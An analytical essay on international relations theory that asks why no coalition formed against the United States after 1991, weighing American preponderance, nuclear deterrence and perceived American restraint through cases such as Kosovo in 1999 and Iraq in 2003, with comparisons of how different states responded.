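# Why No Coalition Formed Against the United States After 1991: Telling Nuclear Deterrence, American Power and Perceived Restraint Apart

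## The missing coalition and what would count as balancing

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving the United States as the world's only superpower. Many scholars of international relations expected the other major powers to combine against it, as European states had once combined against Napoleon and later against Hitler. No such coalition formed. The three competing explanations are that nuclear weapons already kept the major powers safe, that American power was too great to match, and that few governments expected the United States to attack or coerce them. Choosing among these requires some agreement on what would have counted as balancing, but scholars disagree. Some look for an alliance, others look for a global arms race, and others count any expensive military effort to hold the United States back.

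### The theory and its forecasts

The expectation came from balance-of-power theory, which is central to realism, the school that treats international politics as a contest among self-interested states. T.V. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, sets out its premises. No world government protects states from one another, a condition realists call anarchy. States want to survive and remain independent. They grow and gain new technology at different rates, so from time to time one state pulls ahead and seeks to dominate. The states it threatens then build up their own arms or form defensive coalitions, because an unchecked power will sooner or later take away their independence. The standard examples come from Europe, where Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler all sought dominance and met opposing coalitions.

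A system is unipolar when one state, the unipole, is far stronger than all others. According to Paul, the United States accounted for more than 47 percent of the world's military spending in 2004–05 and operated nearly 650 bases around the world. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) calls the system unipolar because American military power has no equal. The decisive element is power projection, the ability to send and sustain military force far from home. Only the United States could do this in every region.

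Two realists made the best-known forecasts in 1993. Christopher Layne argued that unipolarity would soon give way to multipolarity, a system of several great powers, because American dominance would prompt new great powers to rise. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, still described the world as an altered form of the old two-power system rather than a unipolar one. He expected Japan and Germany to become normal great powers, according to the introduction to a roundtable by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015).

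By 2000 Waltz had accepted the label "unipolar". *Structural Realism after the Cold War* called unipolarity "the least durable of international configurations" for two reasons. Dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and weaker states worry about what a dominant power will do later even if it behaves with restraint now. Waltz's candidates for restoring the balance were China, Japan, the European Union or a coalition led by Germany, and, further in the future, Russia. He thought the change away from unipolarity was already under way in Asia.

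Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, conceded that both of the 1993 predictions "were wrong" and offered three reasons. He argued that second-rank powers felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to oppose it, that Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems, and that it is harder to balance against a power that already dominates than against one still rising. Waltz instead defended the theory by arguing that it can predict that a balance will return but not when. Paul objects to that indeterminacy, with reason, because a forecast without a date cannot be proved wrong. Layne's version was easier to test because it included the word "quickly".

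### The vocabulary of balancing

Balancing means building arms or forming military alliances to check a stronger state. A state balances internally when it relies on its own arms and economy, as the Soviet Union did in its Cold War build-up against the United States. It balances externally when it relies on allies, as the Soviet Union and China did when they signed a treaty of friendship, alliance and mutual assistance in February 1950. Writers call both forms "hard" balancing when distinguishing them from soft balancing, which uses diplomacy, institutions or economic policy instead of arms. On 26 March 1999, for instance, Russia and China asked the UN Security Council to demand an end to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and lost the vote twelve to three.

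A state's need to balance depends partly on whether it has a second-strike capability and whether it is protected by extended deterrence. A second-strike capability is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and still retaliate devastatingly. Waltz credited China with one in 2000, citing five to seven missiles able to reach almost any American target and a dozen or more able to reach the west coast. These missiles were immobile and vulnerable, but Waltz doubted that any American president would risk Seattle or San Francisco on the hope of having found them all. Other analysts set a much higher standard for a secure force. Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The United States has made this promise to Japan, and according to Waltz, Japanese officials have indicated that Japan would acquire its own nuclear weapons if the promise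 stopped being reliable.

### Three ways to code the outcome

The narrowest test of balancing is a formal military alliance against the United States. It is easy to apply because governments either sign mutual-defence treaties or they do not. By this test, no balancing has occurred since 1991. Even now, Goldstein (2026), in *Assessing the China-Russia Quasi-Alliance*, finds that the relationship between China and Russia has some features of a military partnership but falls short of a full alliance.

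Monteiro judges balancing by capability instead of treaties. He counts a state as balancing when it tries to match the unipole's ability to project power around the globe. Chinese missiles and submarines designed to keep American forces out of the western Pacific do not qualify, because they leave the United States as the only state able to project power globally.

Michael Beckley, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, rejects this restriction and cites the defence analyst Evan Montgomery in support. They object that such a test treats regional balancing as unrelated to global balancing. By Beckley's figures, Asia holds 60 percent of the world's people and a quarter of its defence spending, and a China that dominated Asia would find it easier to send forces elsewhere. Beckley adds that the Chinese defence budget grew by 170 percent in about a decade, while Monteiro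 stresses that it stayed near two percent of national output throughout. These figures can both be right. A constant share does not suggest a government doing all it can against a rival, but American commanders in the Pacific have to plan for the ships and missiles, whatever share of output paid for them. In a telling precedent that Beckley cites, the United States drove the other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century on a defence budget of one percent of output.

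If balancing includes any costly military effort to limit the United States, even a regional one, then Russia is also balancing. Korolev reduces the existing theories of why no state balances to six conditions that would together guarantee the absence of balancing, and argues that the present system meets only one. Korolev then treats three episodes from Vladimir Putin's foreign policy as cases of hard balancing, but still accepts that the world is militarily unipolar. In this account, states can therefore begin balancing well before a balance of power returns.

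The choice of test affects the result. Under either narrow test, no state has balanced against the United States, which leaves a large absence to explain and no variation with which to explain it. The parity test would also miss governments that feared the United States but responded in less expensive ways, because matching it everywhere is so expensive that even a very frightened government might not try. Using that test also keeps the Chinese build-up from counting against Monteiro's own theory, in which secure nuclear forces remove the need to compete for global power, though the build-up seems hardest for the theory to explain. Under the broad test, Russia and China have balanced, which leaves the narrower questions of why these two states did so and others did not, why they did so in their own regions, and why they did not do so sooner.

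The broad test has its own weakness, which is that states buy weapons for many reasons. In what Layne calls "leash-slipping", states build up their forces to gain an independent foreign policy and not because they fear an attack. Russian arms sales to China raise the same problem, because they strengthened China whether or not Russia meant them to weaken the United States. Weitz (2003), in *Why Russia and China Have Not Formed an Anti-American Alliance*, puts the sales at between 700 million and a billion dollars a year in the 1990s, and they included destroyers with supersonic anti-ship missiles. Yet Weitz traces them mainly to the poverty of Russian arms makers, whose orders from their own government had fallen by more than 90 percent between 1991 and 1995.

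### Russia and China over Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, without authorisation from the UN Security Council, to stop Serbian attacks on Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Russia and China saw a precedent for intervening in a sovereign state over its treatment of a minority, which NATO might one day apply to Chechnya, Tibet or Xinjiang. In May American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said this was a mistake, but China said it was deliberate and cut off military exchanges with the Americans.

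Talk of an alliance between Russia and China followed. *Russia's Response to the NATO Expansion* (Troush, 1999), a report by a Russian analyst, found that opposition to NATO's "military dictate" had come to outweigh all the old reservations about partnership in both Moscow and Beijing. Russia's parliament ratified a border agreement with China by 321 votes to one, though deputies had criticised it two years earlier. Russia's Security Council decided to raise defence spending substantially for 2000. In December, The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia, China cozy up vs. West* reported that Russian, Chinese and American defence analysts all saw Russia and China moving toward a quasi-alliance.

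The most ambitious proposal was a "strategic triangle" of Russia, China and India, suggested by Yevgeny Primakov, then the Russian prime minister. Paul dates it to the spring of 1999 and treats it as part of the reaction to Kosovo. But the Carnegie Endowment (2000) and Iwashita's *Primakov Redux?* both place it in New Delhi in December 1998, three months before the bombing began. Iwashita records that China and India both rejected it immediately. Four years later, Dawn reported, Primakov himself was warning against seeing it as a military or political bloc.

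Russia and China's next steps look even less like an alliance. Russia helped persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms, then agreed to send nearly 3,600 soldiers to the NATO-led peacekeeping force. When Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in July 2001, both governments made clear that they had not wanted a military component. Weitz contrasts this treaty with the one signed in 1950, which bound Moscow and Beijing to mutual defence, and notes that by 2003 the two armies had done none of the training that joint combat operations would require. Chinese officials summed up their policy toward Russia as "three noes": no alliances, no opposition and no targeting of third countries.

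Troush also listed China's reasons for not allying with Russia. An alliance would set China against the countries whose trade and investment it needed most. It would push Japan and South Korea closer to the United States, and it would leave the question of Taiwan unresolved, since China could not settle it without American involvement. Trade figures support the first reason. According to Weitz, China's yearly trade with the United States and with Japan exceeded a hundred billion dollars each by 2003, while its trade with Russia had never passed eleven billion. Many Russians feared becoming the junior partner of a neighbour whose economy had already overtaken theirs.

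The events of 1999 clearly fail both the alliance test and the parity test. They partly meet the broad test, because Russia decided to spend more on defence and gave the crisis as a reason. There is much less evidence of coordinated military balancing. When the United States announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the treaty limiting missile defences, Putin replied that Russia was strong enough to respond on its own.

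### Iraq, 2003, and the dispute over soft balancing

The second near miss involved American allies. In the months before the invasion of Iraq, France and Germany joined Russia in opposing a Security Council resolution that would have authorised force, and on 5 March 2003 the three foreign ministers declared that they would not let one pass. France and Germany also held up NATO help for Turkey, whose bases the United States wanted to use, before giving way. None of these countries raised an army or signed a defence pact to stop the war. The episode therefore meets none of the three military tests, and it counts as balancing only if the definition includes diplomacy.

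Paul and Robert Pape proposed in 2005 that soft balancing should count as balancing. Paul expects it under three conditions: the dominant state's conduct causes growing concern but does not endanger other major powers' sovereignty, the dominant state supplies security and economic benefits that nobody else can replace, and it cannot easily retaliate because the opposition is not overt or not military. Opponents then use votes and vetoes to deny legitimacy to the dominant state's interventions, with an implied threat to go further. Paul's two cases are Kosovo and Iraq. He thinks the vetoes had some practical effect, because many potential allies withheld troops from an occupation of Iraq that the UN had not approved.

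The replies appeared in the same issue of *International Security*. Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, objected that the concept is hard to define or measure and that the behaviour looks identical to ordinary diplomatic friction. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that economic interests, regional security concerns, disagreement over the policy itself and domestic politics could explain the same episodes. Governments had also quarrelled with the United States throughout the Cold War, and when France, an American ally, voted against it, observers did not call that balancing.

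Opposition to the Iraq war counts as balancing only if the opponents wanted to reduce American power in general and not merely to stop one war. Paul's best evidence comes from France, which had favoured a multipolar world for years and whose president, Jacques Chirac, spoke of the Security Council and the European Union as emerging counterweights to the United States. The German evidence is much weaker, because Chancellor Gerhard Schröder used opposition to the war to win the 2002 election. Both countries had also backed the Kosovo war in 1999, which is odd if they were trying to contain American power in general. Lieber and Alexander have the stronger argument, at least about Germany. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, is more willing to broaden the concept of balancing but concludes that even a broad definition does not reconcile balance-of-power theory with the evidence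 against it.

The table sets the three military tests against the two near misses and the later regional build-ups.

| Test | Russia and China, 1999 | France and Germany, 2003 | Later Russian and Chinese regional efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal military alliance | No | No | No |
| Attempt to match American power projection worldwide | No | No | No, on Monteiro's reading |
| Any costly military effort to limit the United States | In part | No | Yes, on the readings of Beckley and Korolev |

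The outcome is most usefully defined by the first two rows together: no military coalition formed against the United States, and no state attempted global parity with it. The regional build-ups by Russia and China in the third row belong in a separate record, with their dates and apparent targets. Including them in the main outcome would hide the absence of a coalition, which surprised the realists of 1993, but leaving them out altogether would discard the best available evidence about when a major power starts to resist American power. Diplomatic opposition without arms does not count as balancing in either record, though it can show how far other governments trusted the United States.

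## Stating the three explanations so that they predict different things

An explanation of why something did not happen is easy to protect from contrary evidence. Simms's *Introduction* (2011) to a journal symposium on Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth's *World Out of Balance* (2008) compares the missing coalition to the dog that did not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. In their reply to critics in the same issue, Brooks and Wohlforth complained that balance-of-power realists could claim any outcome as a success. If China had raised its defence spending to 15 percent of national output, they wrote, Layne would have said that balancing had begun. China kept its spending near 2 percent, and Layne counted its economic growth as balancing instead.

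A government that does nothing may be overawed by American power, secure because of nuclear deterrence, or unworried about American intentions, so its inaction fits the preponderance, nuclear and benign-intent explanations alike. These explanations can be shown to be wrong only if their supporters spell out the causal steps. The steps imply which states should balance first and what should provoke them, and the explanations differ on both points.

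### Preponderance: too costly to match

Brooks and Wohlforth think Russia and China would probably be contending for global leadership if the burden were not prohibitive, so they do not assume that other governments are content. According to Simms, their account is that the other major powers hold back partly to save money and, in China's case, partly to avoid provoking countermeasures before it is ready.

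Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, had already challenged the common view that unipolarity would be brief and violent. He argued that it was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was an American failure to stay involved abroad. He thought no state was likely to be able to take on the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades. Monteiro credits the article with ending the consensus of the 1990s.

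The argument depends on the size of the American lead. By Brooks and Wohlforth's figures for 2006, which Charles Glaser cites in the symposium, the United States had 46 percent of the major powers' combined gross domestic product. The others had 54 percent, so a coalition would have needed about 85 percent of their output to equal the American economy. No coalition could have reached that total without several American allies.

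The military gap was even wider. In the late nineteenth century Britain tried to keep a navy as powerful as the next two combined. By 2014, according to Monteiro, eighteen countries operated ocean-going war fleets, and the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen put together. The American budget for military research alone equalled about 80 percent of China's total defence spending, so a challenger would have to catch up with forces that were still improving. The United States could also afford its lead. Brooks and Wohlforth put American defence spending at 7 to 12 percent of output at the height of the Cold War and at 4.5 percent in 2011. Over the two decades after the Cold War, the other major powers' combined defence spending fell as a share of their output.

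Under the preponderance explanation, opposition to a state grows with its power only up to a threshold. Beyond that threshold, more power discourages opposition, because other governments conclude that they could not respond effectively and stop trying. The United States crossed the threshold without having to defeat a coalition. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth point out in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity* that it was already the leading state in material terms before the Cold War ended. The end of the Cold War then increased its lead. A coalition would therefore have faced the harder task Layne described, balancing against a power that was already dominant.

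The first state to try to catch up with the United States would also have risked a reaction from its neighbours. Campbell Craig, a historian of nuclear politics, explained this part of the theory in an interview with the international relations website E-IR. All the potential rivals are in the Eastern Hemisphere, close to other strong states that would be alarmed before the United States was. A growing Chinese fleet, for example, would worry Japan and India years before it worried the United States. Japan and India could arm in response or move closer to the United States, and China would face a regional arms race before it had gained anything globally.

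The collective-action problem also makes a shared effort unlikely. A state that goes first immediately faces higher military spending, lost trade and American hostility. Every other major power would benefit from a weaker United States, including those that had stayed out, so each government does better if another one leads. And because a coalition would need nearly all the major powers, one large holdout could prevent it.

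Whether this explanation can be tested depends on how unipolarity is defined. The online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) quotes Wohlforth as defining a unipolar system as "one in which a counterbalance is impossible". Under that definition, successful balancing would show only that the system had not been unipolar. *World Out of Balance* instead defines a system as unipolar when one state's share of capabilities puts it in a class by itself. Evidence can then show whether other states balance, and Brooks and Wohlforth predict that they won't as long as power remains heavily concentrated in American hands.

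The forecast does not specify the share of output or technology at which the concentration would end, so any case of a state balancing while the gap narrows would be open to dispute. Brooks and Wohlforth also concede that other states might accept extreme sacrifices if the United States began a campaign of global conquest, although they think this very improbable. The sacrifices that states consider too great therefore depend partly on how dangerous the leader seems.

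### Nuclear weapons: survival without allies

States balance to avoid conquest, and a state with a second-strike capability can avoid it alone, because it could still devastate the attacker's cities after losing every conventional battle. Allies and extra divisions add little to that protection, and trying to match the leader could make the state less safe by bringing on a crisis that ended in nuclear war. Monteiro, replying to his reviewers in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, argues that in a world without nuclear weapons, by contrast, states protect themselves best by matching one another's forces, through their own efforts or alliances, so no state's military lead lasts.

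Waltz accepted much of this reasoning. According to MacDonald (2018), he came to believe that nuclear weapons make war almost impossible between the states that own them, regardless of their other resources. Yet he continued to predict that other powers would balance against the United States. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because if a modest arsenal protects a state however unequal the distribution of power, inequality should not frighten it into balancing.

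*American Power Preponderance and the Nuclear Revolution* (Craig 2009) applies Waltz's nuclear reasoning to the question of why no coalition formed against the United States. The phrase "nuclear revolution" comes from Robert Jervis, who argued in the 1980s that thermonuclear bombs and intercontinental missiles made major war senseless and would push large states toward stability and compromise. Craig thought Brooks and Wohlforth's theory would be considerably stronger if it included this logic. He did not share their hope for indefinite American preponderance, because the danger of nuclear war would persist under it, and he looked instead to an eventual world state. In the E-IR interview, he added as evidence that no state since 1945 has attacked a nuclear-armed state with the aim of threatening its survival.

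Nuclear-armed states have still fought each other and been attacked. Layne, reviewing Monteiro's book, lists the 1969 border clashes between the Soviet Union and China, the 1973 Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel, and the 1999 war between India and Pakistan. These cases are compatible with Craig's claim if the attackers had limited aims. But they show that a government can be safe from conquest and still have reasons to keep a large army.

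Deudney (2011), in *Unipolarity and Nuclear Weapons*, observed that nearly every account of unipolarity mentions nuclear weapons, but almost no analysis of nuclear weapons considers unipolarity. He found a near consensus that these weapons deter conflict by making war vastly more destructive, and he reduced the question of how they relate to unipolarity to one about how deterrence and unipolarity affect each other. He also noted that theorists still disagree about what a state needs to deter others and how easily deterrence can fail.

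The nuclear explanation's predictions depend on what kind of force deterrence requires. If a handful of missiles that might survive an attack is enough, as Waltz believed, China was secure throughout the 1990s and had no need to balance. If deterrence requires a large force that would certainly survive, China was vulnerable, and the explanation predicts that it would have hurried to build one. Researchers have to choose between these standards before looking at what China built if the test is to be fair.

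Paul's account of soft balancing fits the nuclear explanation, because governments that do not fear for their sovereignty can oppose the United States with votes instead of arms. But Craig and Monteiro both argue that even a small arsenal can deter American coercion, which gives small, hostile states that fear an American attack a reason to want one and gives the United States a reason to stop them. Michael Beckley objected in the roundtable that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Monteiro answered that the likeliest candidates, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, already had programmes by then. His answer explains why few countries started programmes after 1991, but a programme that began during the Cold War cannot have begun as a response to unipolarity.

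A more serious objection is that governments worry about more than conquest. Glenn (2011), in *The Flawed Logic of a MAD Man*, accused Craig of treating security as if it meant only territorial security. States still have reason to balance with conventional forces on what Glenn calls secondary issues. Beckley gives examples from China, whose leaders want control of Taiwan and of disputed territory held by about half a dozen other countries, fewer American alliances along their coast, and secure routes for imported resources. Nuclear weapons do not achieve any of these aims, and may even encourage conventional competition. Beckley cites the China specialist Avery Goldstein's view that Chinese leaders apparently believe nuclear deterrence makes it safe to use conventional force. If so, a secure arsenal could be followed by more conventional arming, the opposite of what the simple nuclear explanation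 predicts.

### Benign intent: power without threat

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not power alone. How threatening a state is also depends on how close it is, its ability to attack, and signs of aggressive intentions. Under this balance-of-threat theory, a very powerful state may face no coalition if it is far away and appears to want nothing that others would fight to keep.

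Glaser applied the theory to the United States in *Why Unipolarity Doesn't Matter (Much)*, his contribution to the symposium. American forces are far larger and more capable than any other country's, but other governments cannot infer Washington's intentions from the size of those forces. Most major powers believe that the United States is probably seeking security for itself and has no interest in conquering or coercing them. They see little danger to their vital interests, so they are unwilling to make the huge effort that balancing would require. In Glaser's view, the European Union could have competed but had no reason to.

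Glaser treats China as a partial exception. China is not confident of American intentions, especially over Taiwan, and has invested in forces that would offset American ones there. It has not begun a full-scale build-up because it does not think American goals require one. The explanation therefore makes a more specific prediction than a general claim that other states trusted the United States. Each government's military effort should rise and fall with its own fears and be directed at the dispute that causes them.

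Lieber and Alexander reached a similar conclusion about the years after the September 2001 terrorist attacks. They argued that American strategy threatened terrorist groups and a few hostile regimes, and so gave the other major powers little reason to compete.

Arguments about American benevolence often include claims that have little to do with intentions. Layne, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, notes that some writers emphasise the security and economic benefits of American dominance to other states, while others emphasise the appeal of American ideology and culture. Benefits are a separate cause from intentions, because a government could distrust Washington and still value American protection and market access too much to risk losing them. Such a government would put up with an alarming American action and turn away only when the benefits stopped, whereas a government that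 relied on American good intentions would react to the action itself.

G. John Ikenberry explains how a very strong state can make its restraint credible. As Erik Voeten, another contributor to the symposium, summarises the bargain, the leading state binds itself to international institutions that limit how far it can abuse its power, and in return the institutions take a form that suits its long-term interests. Brooks and Wohlforth, however, hold that institutions place no meaningful constraint on the United States. Voeten points out that if they are right, other governments cannot be joining American-led institutions to restrain American power, unless their leaders are deluded. Ikenberry's version of benign intent is thus incompatible with the preponderance theorists' view of institutions, although both predict that no coalition will form.

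The benign-intent explanation also becomes circular if we infer trust from the absence of balancing. Evidence of what governments believed must come from other sources, such as internal assessments, military plans or leaders' explanations of their budgets. Failed attempts to balance are also informative. Glaser argues that if Europeans came to see the United States as an enemy, they might never manage to integrate their forces, but influential leaders would at least press for higher spending and closer coordination. He cites historical research by Wohlforth and others which found that states tried to oppose the rise of almost every would-be hegemon, but that collective-action problems usually defeated them. Under the preponderance explanation, governments may not even try, because they can see in advance that they would fail. Records showing that governments feared the United States, considered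 what balancing would require and gave up would therefore favour preponderance. If governments hardly discussed balancing, benign intent would be more plausible.

### Where the explanations mix

Few of these writers rely on a single cause. Craig accepts Brooks and Wohlforth's conclusion and adds another reason for it, that a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal is already safe without closing the gap in power. If the American lead shrinks, the preponderance explanation predicts that balancing will begin, but under Craig's nuclear logic rivals would still have a reason to hold back, because their arsenals would protect them as well as before.

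Glaser also uses nuclear weapons in the argument, but against the preponderance explanation. An alliance does not have to match American power to defend itself, because attacking across an ocean costs much more than defending home territory. Glaser measures the difference with the offence–defence balance, the ratio between what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory and what the defender has spent to hold it. If, for illustration, the ratio were three to one and both sides devoted the same share of output to the contest, a defensive coalition would need a third of American output. With the 2006 figures, that is about 15 percent of the major-power total instead of 46. Nuclear weapons raise the ratio much further. Glaser estimates that taking away another major power's ability to retaliate would cost orders of magnitude more than maintaining that ability.

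This weakens the claim that balancing was futile. The size of the American lead can explain why no state tried to match American power projection worldwide, but it explains less well why no defensive alliance formed, since that would have required far less military power. Glaser adds that the same advantages of defence make American power less threatening. Distance and nuclear weapons therefore reduce the need for a coalition while making an effective one easier to build.

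Ikenberry's argument for restraint also relies partly on nuclear deterrence. In a passage from *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) that Layne quotes, Ikenberry says that other great powers can tolerate American power more easily because the United States cannot use it to conquer a nuclear-armed state: "Deterrence replaces alliance counterbalancing." If that is correct, some of what looks like trust in American intentions is confidence in deterrence. States without nuclear weapons would have less of that confidence, unless an ally's arsenal protected them.

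Much of the dispute depends on what governments want. Brooks and Wohlforth reply to Glaser that his argument works only if protecting a state's survival is the sole motive for balancing. Their case studies of earlier great powers found that status and lesser security interests also drove states to compete with the leader. Layne makes the same point about Germany before 1914, which built battleships partly because a large navy was a mark of great-power rank, although Britain did not threaten its survival. If governments mainly want to survive, either nuclear weapons or benign American intentions could be enough to keep them from balancing. If they also want prestige and control over their neighbourhoods, these two factors leave much unexplained, and the difficulty of competing becomes a more important part of the answer.

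Monteiro defends the narrower assumption. He shares it with Waltz and with John Mearsheimer, a realist who is much more pessimistic about relations between great powers, so the assumption alone cannot produce his conclusions. He adds that if a theorist assumes ambition grows with wealth, rivalry follows from the assumption and the theory has explained nothing. This is a reasonable defence of a theoretical model, but it does not establish what the Chinese or Russian government wanted, and Beckley's list of Chinese aims is evidence that at least one major power wanted more than survival. Glenn, a balance-of-power realist who also gives weight to wider aims, predicts that a balance will return but says that no country or coalition is yet able to restore it. For the present, Glenn is therefore relying on the preponderance explanation.

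### Monteiro's two conditions and Layne's objection

A nuclear arsenal protects a state from conquest, but Monteiro assumes that a state also needs wealth to remain viable in the long term. He therefore argues that nuclear weapons stop a major power from balancing only if the unipole meets two conditions. It must accommodate the major power's economic growth, which rules out disrupting its trade, investment or supply of raw materials. It must also uphold the military status quo in the major power's region, without trying to extend its own dominance there.

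If the unipole breaks either condition, the major power has reason to build conventional forces beyond what deterrence requires. An American withdrawal from the region would also lead to a buildup, because the states there would arm against one another, and the gap between them and the United States would shrink. Monteiro uses the two conditions to explain why China remained a regional military power with limited nuclear and conventional forces, even though its economy is larger relative to the American one than the Soviet economy ever was. The United States had accommodated China's growth and left the status quo in East Asia alone.

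Layne argues that this reasoning contradicts itself, writing that "either the nuclear revolution works, or it does not." Monteiro says major powers avoid challenging the unipole because any conflict might become a nuclear war. But a nuclear war would be just as destructive if the unipole had provoked it by economic containment. If the fear of escalation prevents a challenge when there is no containment, it should also prevent one when there is.

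Layne adds that a challenge would be irrational even for a state under economic pressure. Containment works slowly and often fails, because the coalitions that impose sanctions tend to break up. Layne cites the European sanctions against Russia, which the French president was already proposing to lift in January 2015, less than a year after they began. A state in this position would do better to wait, because a military challenge carries an immediate risk of catastrophe and might tempt the unipole into a preventive war.

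Monteiro replied that Layne had misread the theory, in which states balance only when their survival is at stake. If the unipole respects both conditions, a nuclear state's survival is virtually assured. If it breaks one, the state's survival is in danger sooner or later, so peace no longer gives the state what it most wants and war is no longer unthinkable. Conventional arms then make the unipole's policy riskier and more expensive to continue. The unipole would have no reason to start a preventive nuclear war, because its own arsenal would still protect it. Monteiro also thought it made little sense for a state to play for time while its position deteriorated. He was surprised that Layne advised this, since Layne had argued for decades that rising powers balance against even the most benevolent unipole.

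The reply removes the formal contradiction, because fear of nuclear war can deter a state that has little to gain from a challenge without deterring one that expects to decline if it does nothing. Monteiro's remark about Layne's record is weaker, because Layne was reasoning from Monteiro's premises, not his own. The theory is more persuasive about regional military pressure than about economic containment. Missiles and submarines can make it dangerous for American ships to operate near the Chinese coast, but it is less clear how they would reopen a market the United States had closed.

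The second condition is also hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as the status quo. The United States already dominates East Asia militarily. Layne and Beckley both argue that China wants to change this, so an American policy of merely upholding existing arrangements could still look threatening to Beijing. NATO's expansion is easier to classify. Layne offered Russian opposition to it as evidence against the theory, and Monteiro answered that the theory predicts such opposition, since the expansion changed the status quo in Russia's region. His answer is fair, but the same reasoning could make the theory impossible to refute, because anyone who sees balancing can look back and find an American action that broke one of the conditions. A test therefore has to classify American conduct before looking at the response.

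The conditions also bring Monteiro's argument close to the benign-intent explanation, because both predict balancing when American policy becomes more threatening. They differ over a wealthy state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear protector. If the United States behaves with restraint, the benign-intent explanation predicts that this state will feel no need to balance. Monteiro's reasoning about a non-nuclear world implies that it will still try to match the strongest state or find allies, because nothing else guarantees its survival. This case is easy to miss in Monteiro's categories because he uses nuclear weapons to measure whether a state could defend itself against the United States, and so places Japan in the same class of minor powers as the island of Nauru.

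### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different things when one condition changes and the others stay the same. If the American lead shrinks while American policy and the security of other states' arsenals stay the same, only the preponderance explanation predicts more balancing. If American policy turns hostile while the lead stays large, the benign-intent explanation predicts balancing by the states that feel threatened, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. Monteiro predicts balancing by nuclear-armed major powers that come under economic or regional pressure. Brooks and Wohlforth predict none unless the hostility approaches a campaign of conquest.

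A new American weapon that could destroy or block another state's nuclear missiles would be the clearest trigger for a response under the nuclear explanation. Shortly before the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, promised to do everything possible to counter such threats as they appeared, which Glenn quotes against Craig. The nuclear explanation is consistent with Russia building more survivable missiles in response, but a Russian effort to match American conventional forces around the world would be hard to explain on nuclear grounds.

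The table gives the nuclear explanation two rows because its simple form and Monteiro's conditional form make different predictions about secure nuclear powers' responses to American pressure.

| Explanation | States that should balance first | Change that should set balancing off | Form it should take | Observation that would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | The states closest to the United States in economic and technological strength, above all those that already want a larger role | A much smaller American lead, or a group of states that solves its collective-action problem | A build-up by the leading challenger, then alliances once success looks possible | Sustained, costly balancing while the American lead is still very large |
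| Nuclear, simple form | Capable states with neither a secure arsenal nor a reliable nuclear protector | Loss of a second-strike capability, or of confidence in an ally's nuclear promise | More survivable nuclear forces, a first nuclear arsenal, or a new nuclear ally | A state with a secure arsenal that builds large conventional forces or joins an alliance to check the United States |
| Nuclear, with Monteiro's two conditions | Nuclear-armed major powers whose growth or region comes under American pressure | American economic containment, or an American attempt to change the regional status quo | Conventional forces beyond the needs of deterrence, eventually including global power projection | A secure nuclear power that seeks global parity while the United States meets both conditions, or that does not respond after the United States clearly breaks one |
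| Benign intent | States with a dispute over vital interests with the United States, whether or not they have nuclear weapons | American conduct that makes attack or coercion seem likely | Military effort directed at the specific threat, and alliances among the states that share it | Capable governments that privately expect American attack or coercion and make no attempt to balance |

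## Comparing states that had the bomb, American protection or neither

From 1991 to about 2008 every government faced the same overwhelmingly strong United States, but governments differed in whether they had nuclear weapons, whether the United States protected them and whether they trusted it. Comparing them is therefore a fair way to test the nuclear and benign-intent explanations. It is a poorer test of preponderance, because a condition common to all states cannot by itself explain why they behaved differently. Only what a government's leaders wrote and which weapons they bought can show whether American strength kept that government from opposing the United States.

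| States | Own nuclear force | American ally | Trusted American intentions | What the group can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, China | Yes, though China's was small | No | No | Nuclear security against preponderance |
| Britain, France | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Very little, because all three explanations predict inaction |
| Germany, Japan | No | Yes | Mostly | Benign intent against preponderance |
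| Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, South Africa | No, once South Africa had dismantled its weapons | No | Mostly | Benign intent against the nuclear explanation |
| Iraq, Serbia, Libya, Iran, North Korea | No, until North Korea's test in 2006 | No | No | Whether fear without nuclear security leads to balancing |

A government counts as trusting if it did not expect the United States to attack or coerce it over vital interests. India fits none of the rows well because it did not openly test nuclear weapons until 1998, had no American guarantee, and worried mainly about Pakistan and China.

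Defence budgets give a rough idea of how much effort each state put into its military. For 2008 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American spending at about 4.3 percent of output, Russian at 3.5, Indian at 2.6, British at 2.5, French at 2.3, Chinese at 2.0, German at 1.3 and Japanese at 0.9. The view that states held back because they saw American intentions as benign fits the low German and Japanese figures and the high Russian one. It does not fit China, whose leaders were deeply suspicious of the United States but spent a smaller share than France. Spending also had other causes, such as Russia's two wars in Chechnya.

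### Russia: conventional weakness and nuclear doctrine

Russia objected to NATO's expansion and to the bombing of Yugoslavia, so trust in American intentions poorly explains its restraint. Its published military doctrines, which described how it expected to fight and against whom, give some indication of whether its leaders thought they were safe or merely too weak to compete.

President Boris Yeltsin approved Russia's first military doctrine by edict on 2 November 1993 (Russian Federation 1993). His Security Council had discussed the draft on 3 and 6 October, just before and after the army shelled the parliament on his orders. According to the military news site DefenceTalk, the doctrine declared that Russia had no potential adversaries and treated nuclear weapons as a political deterrent, not as a means of fighting wars.

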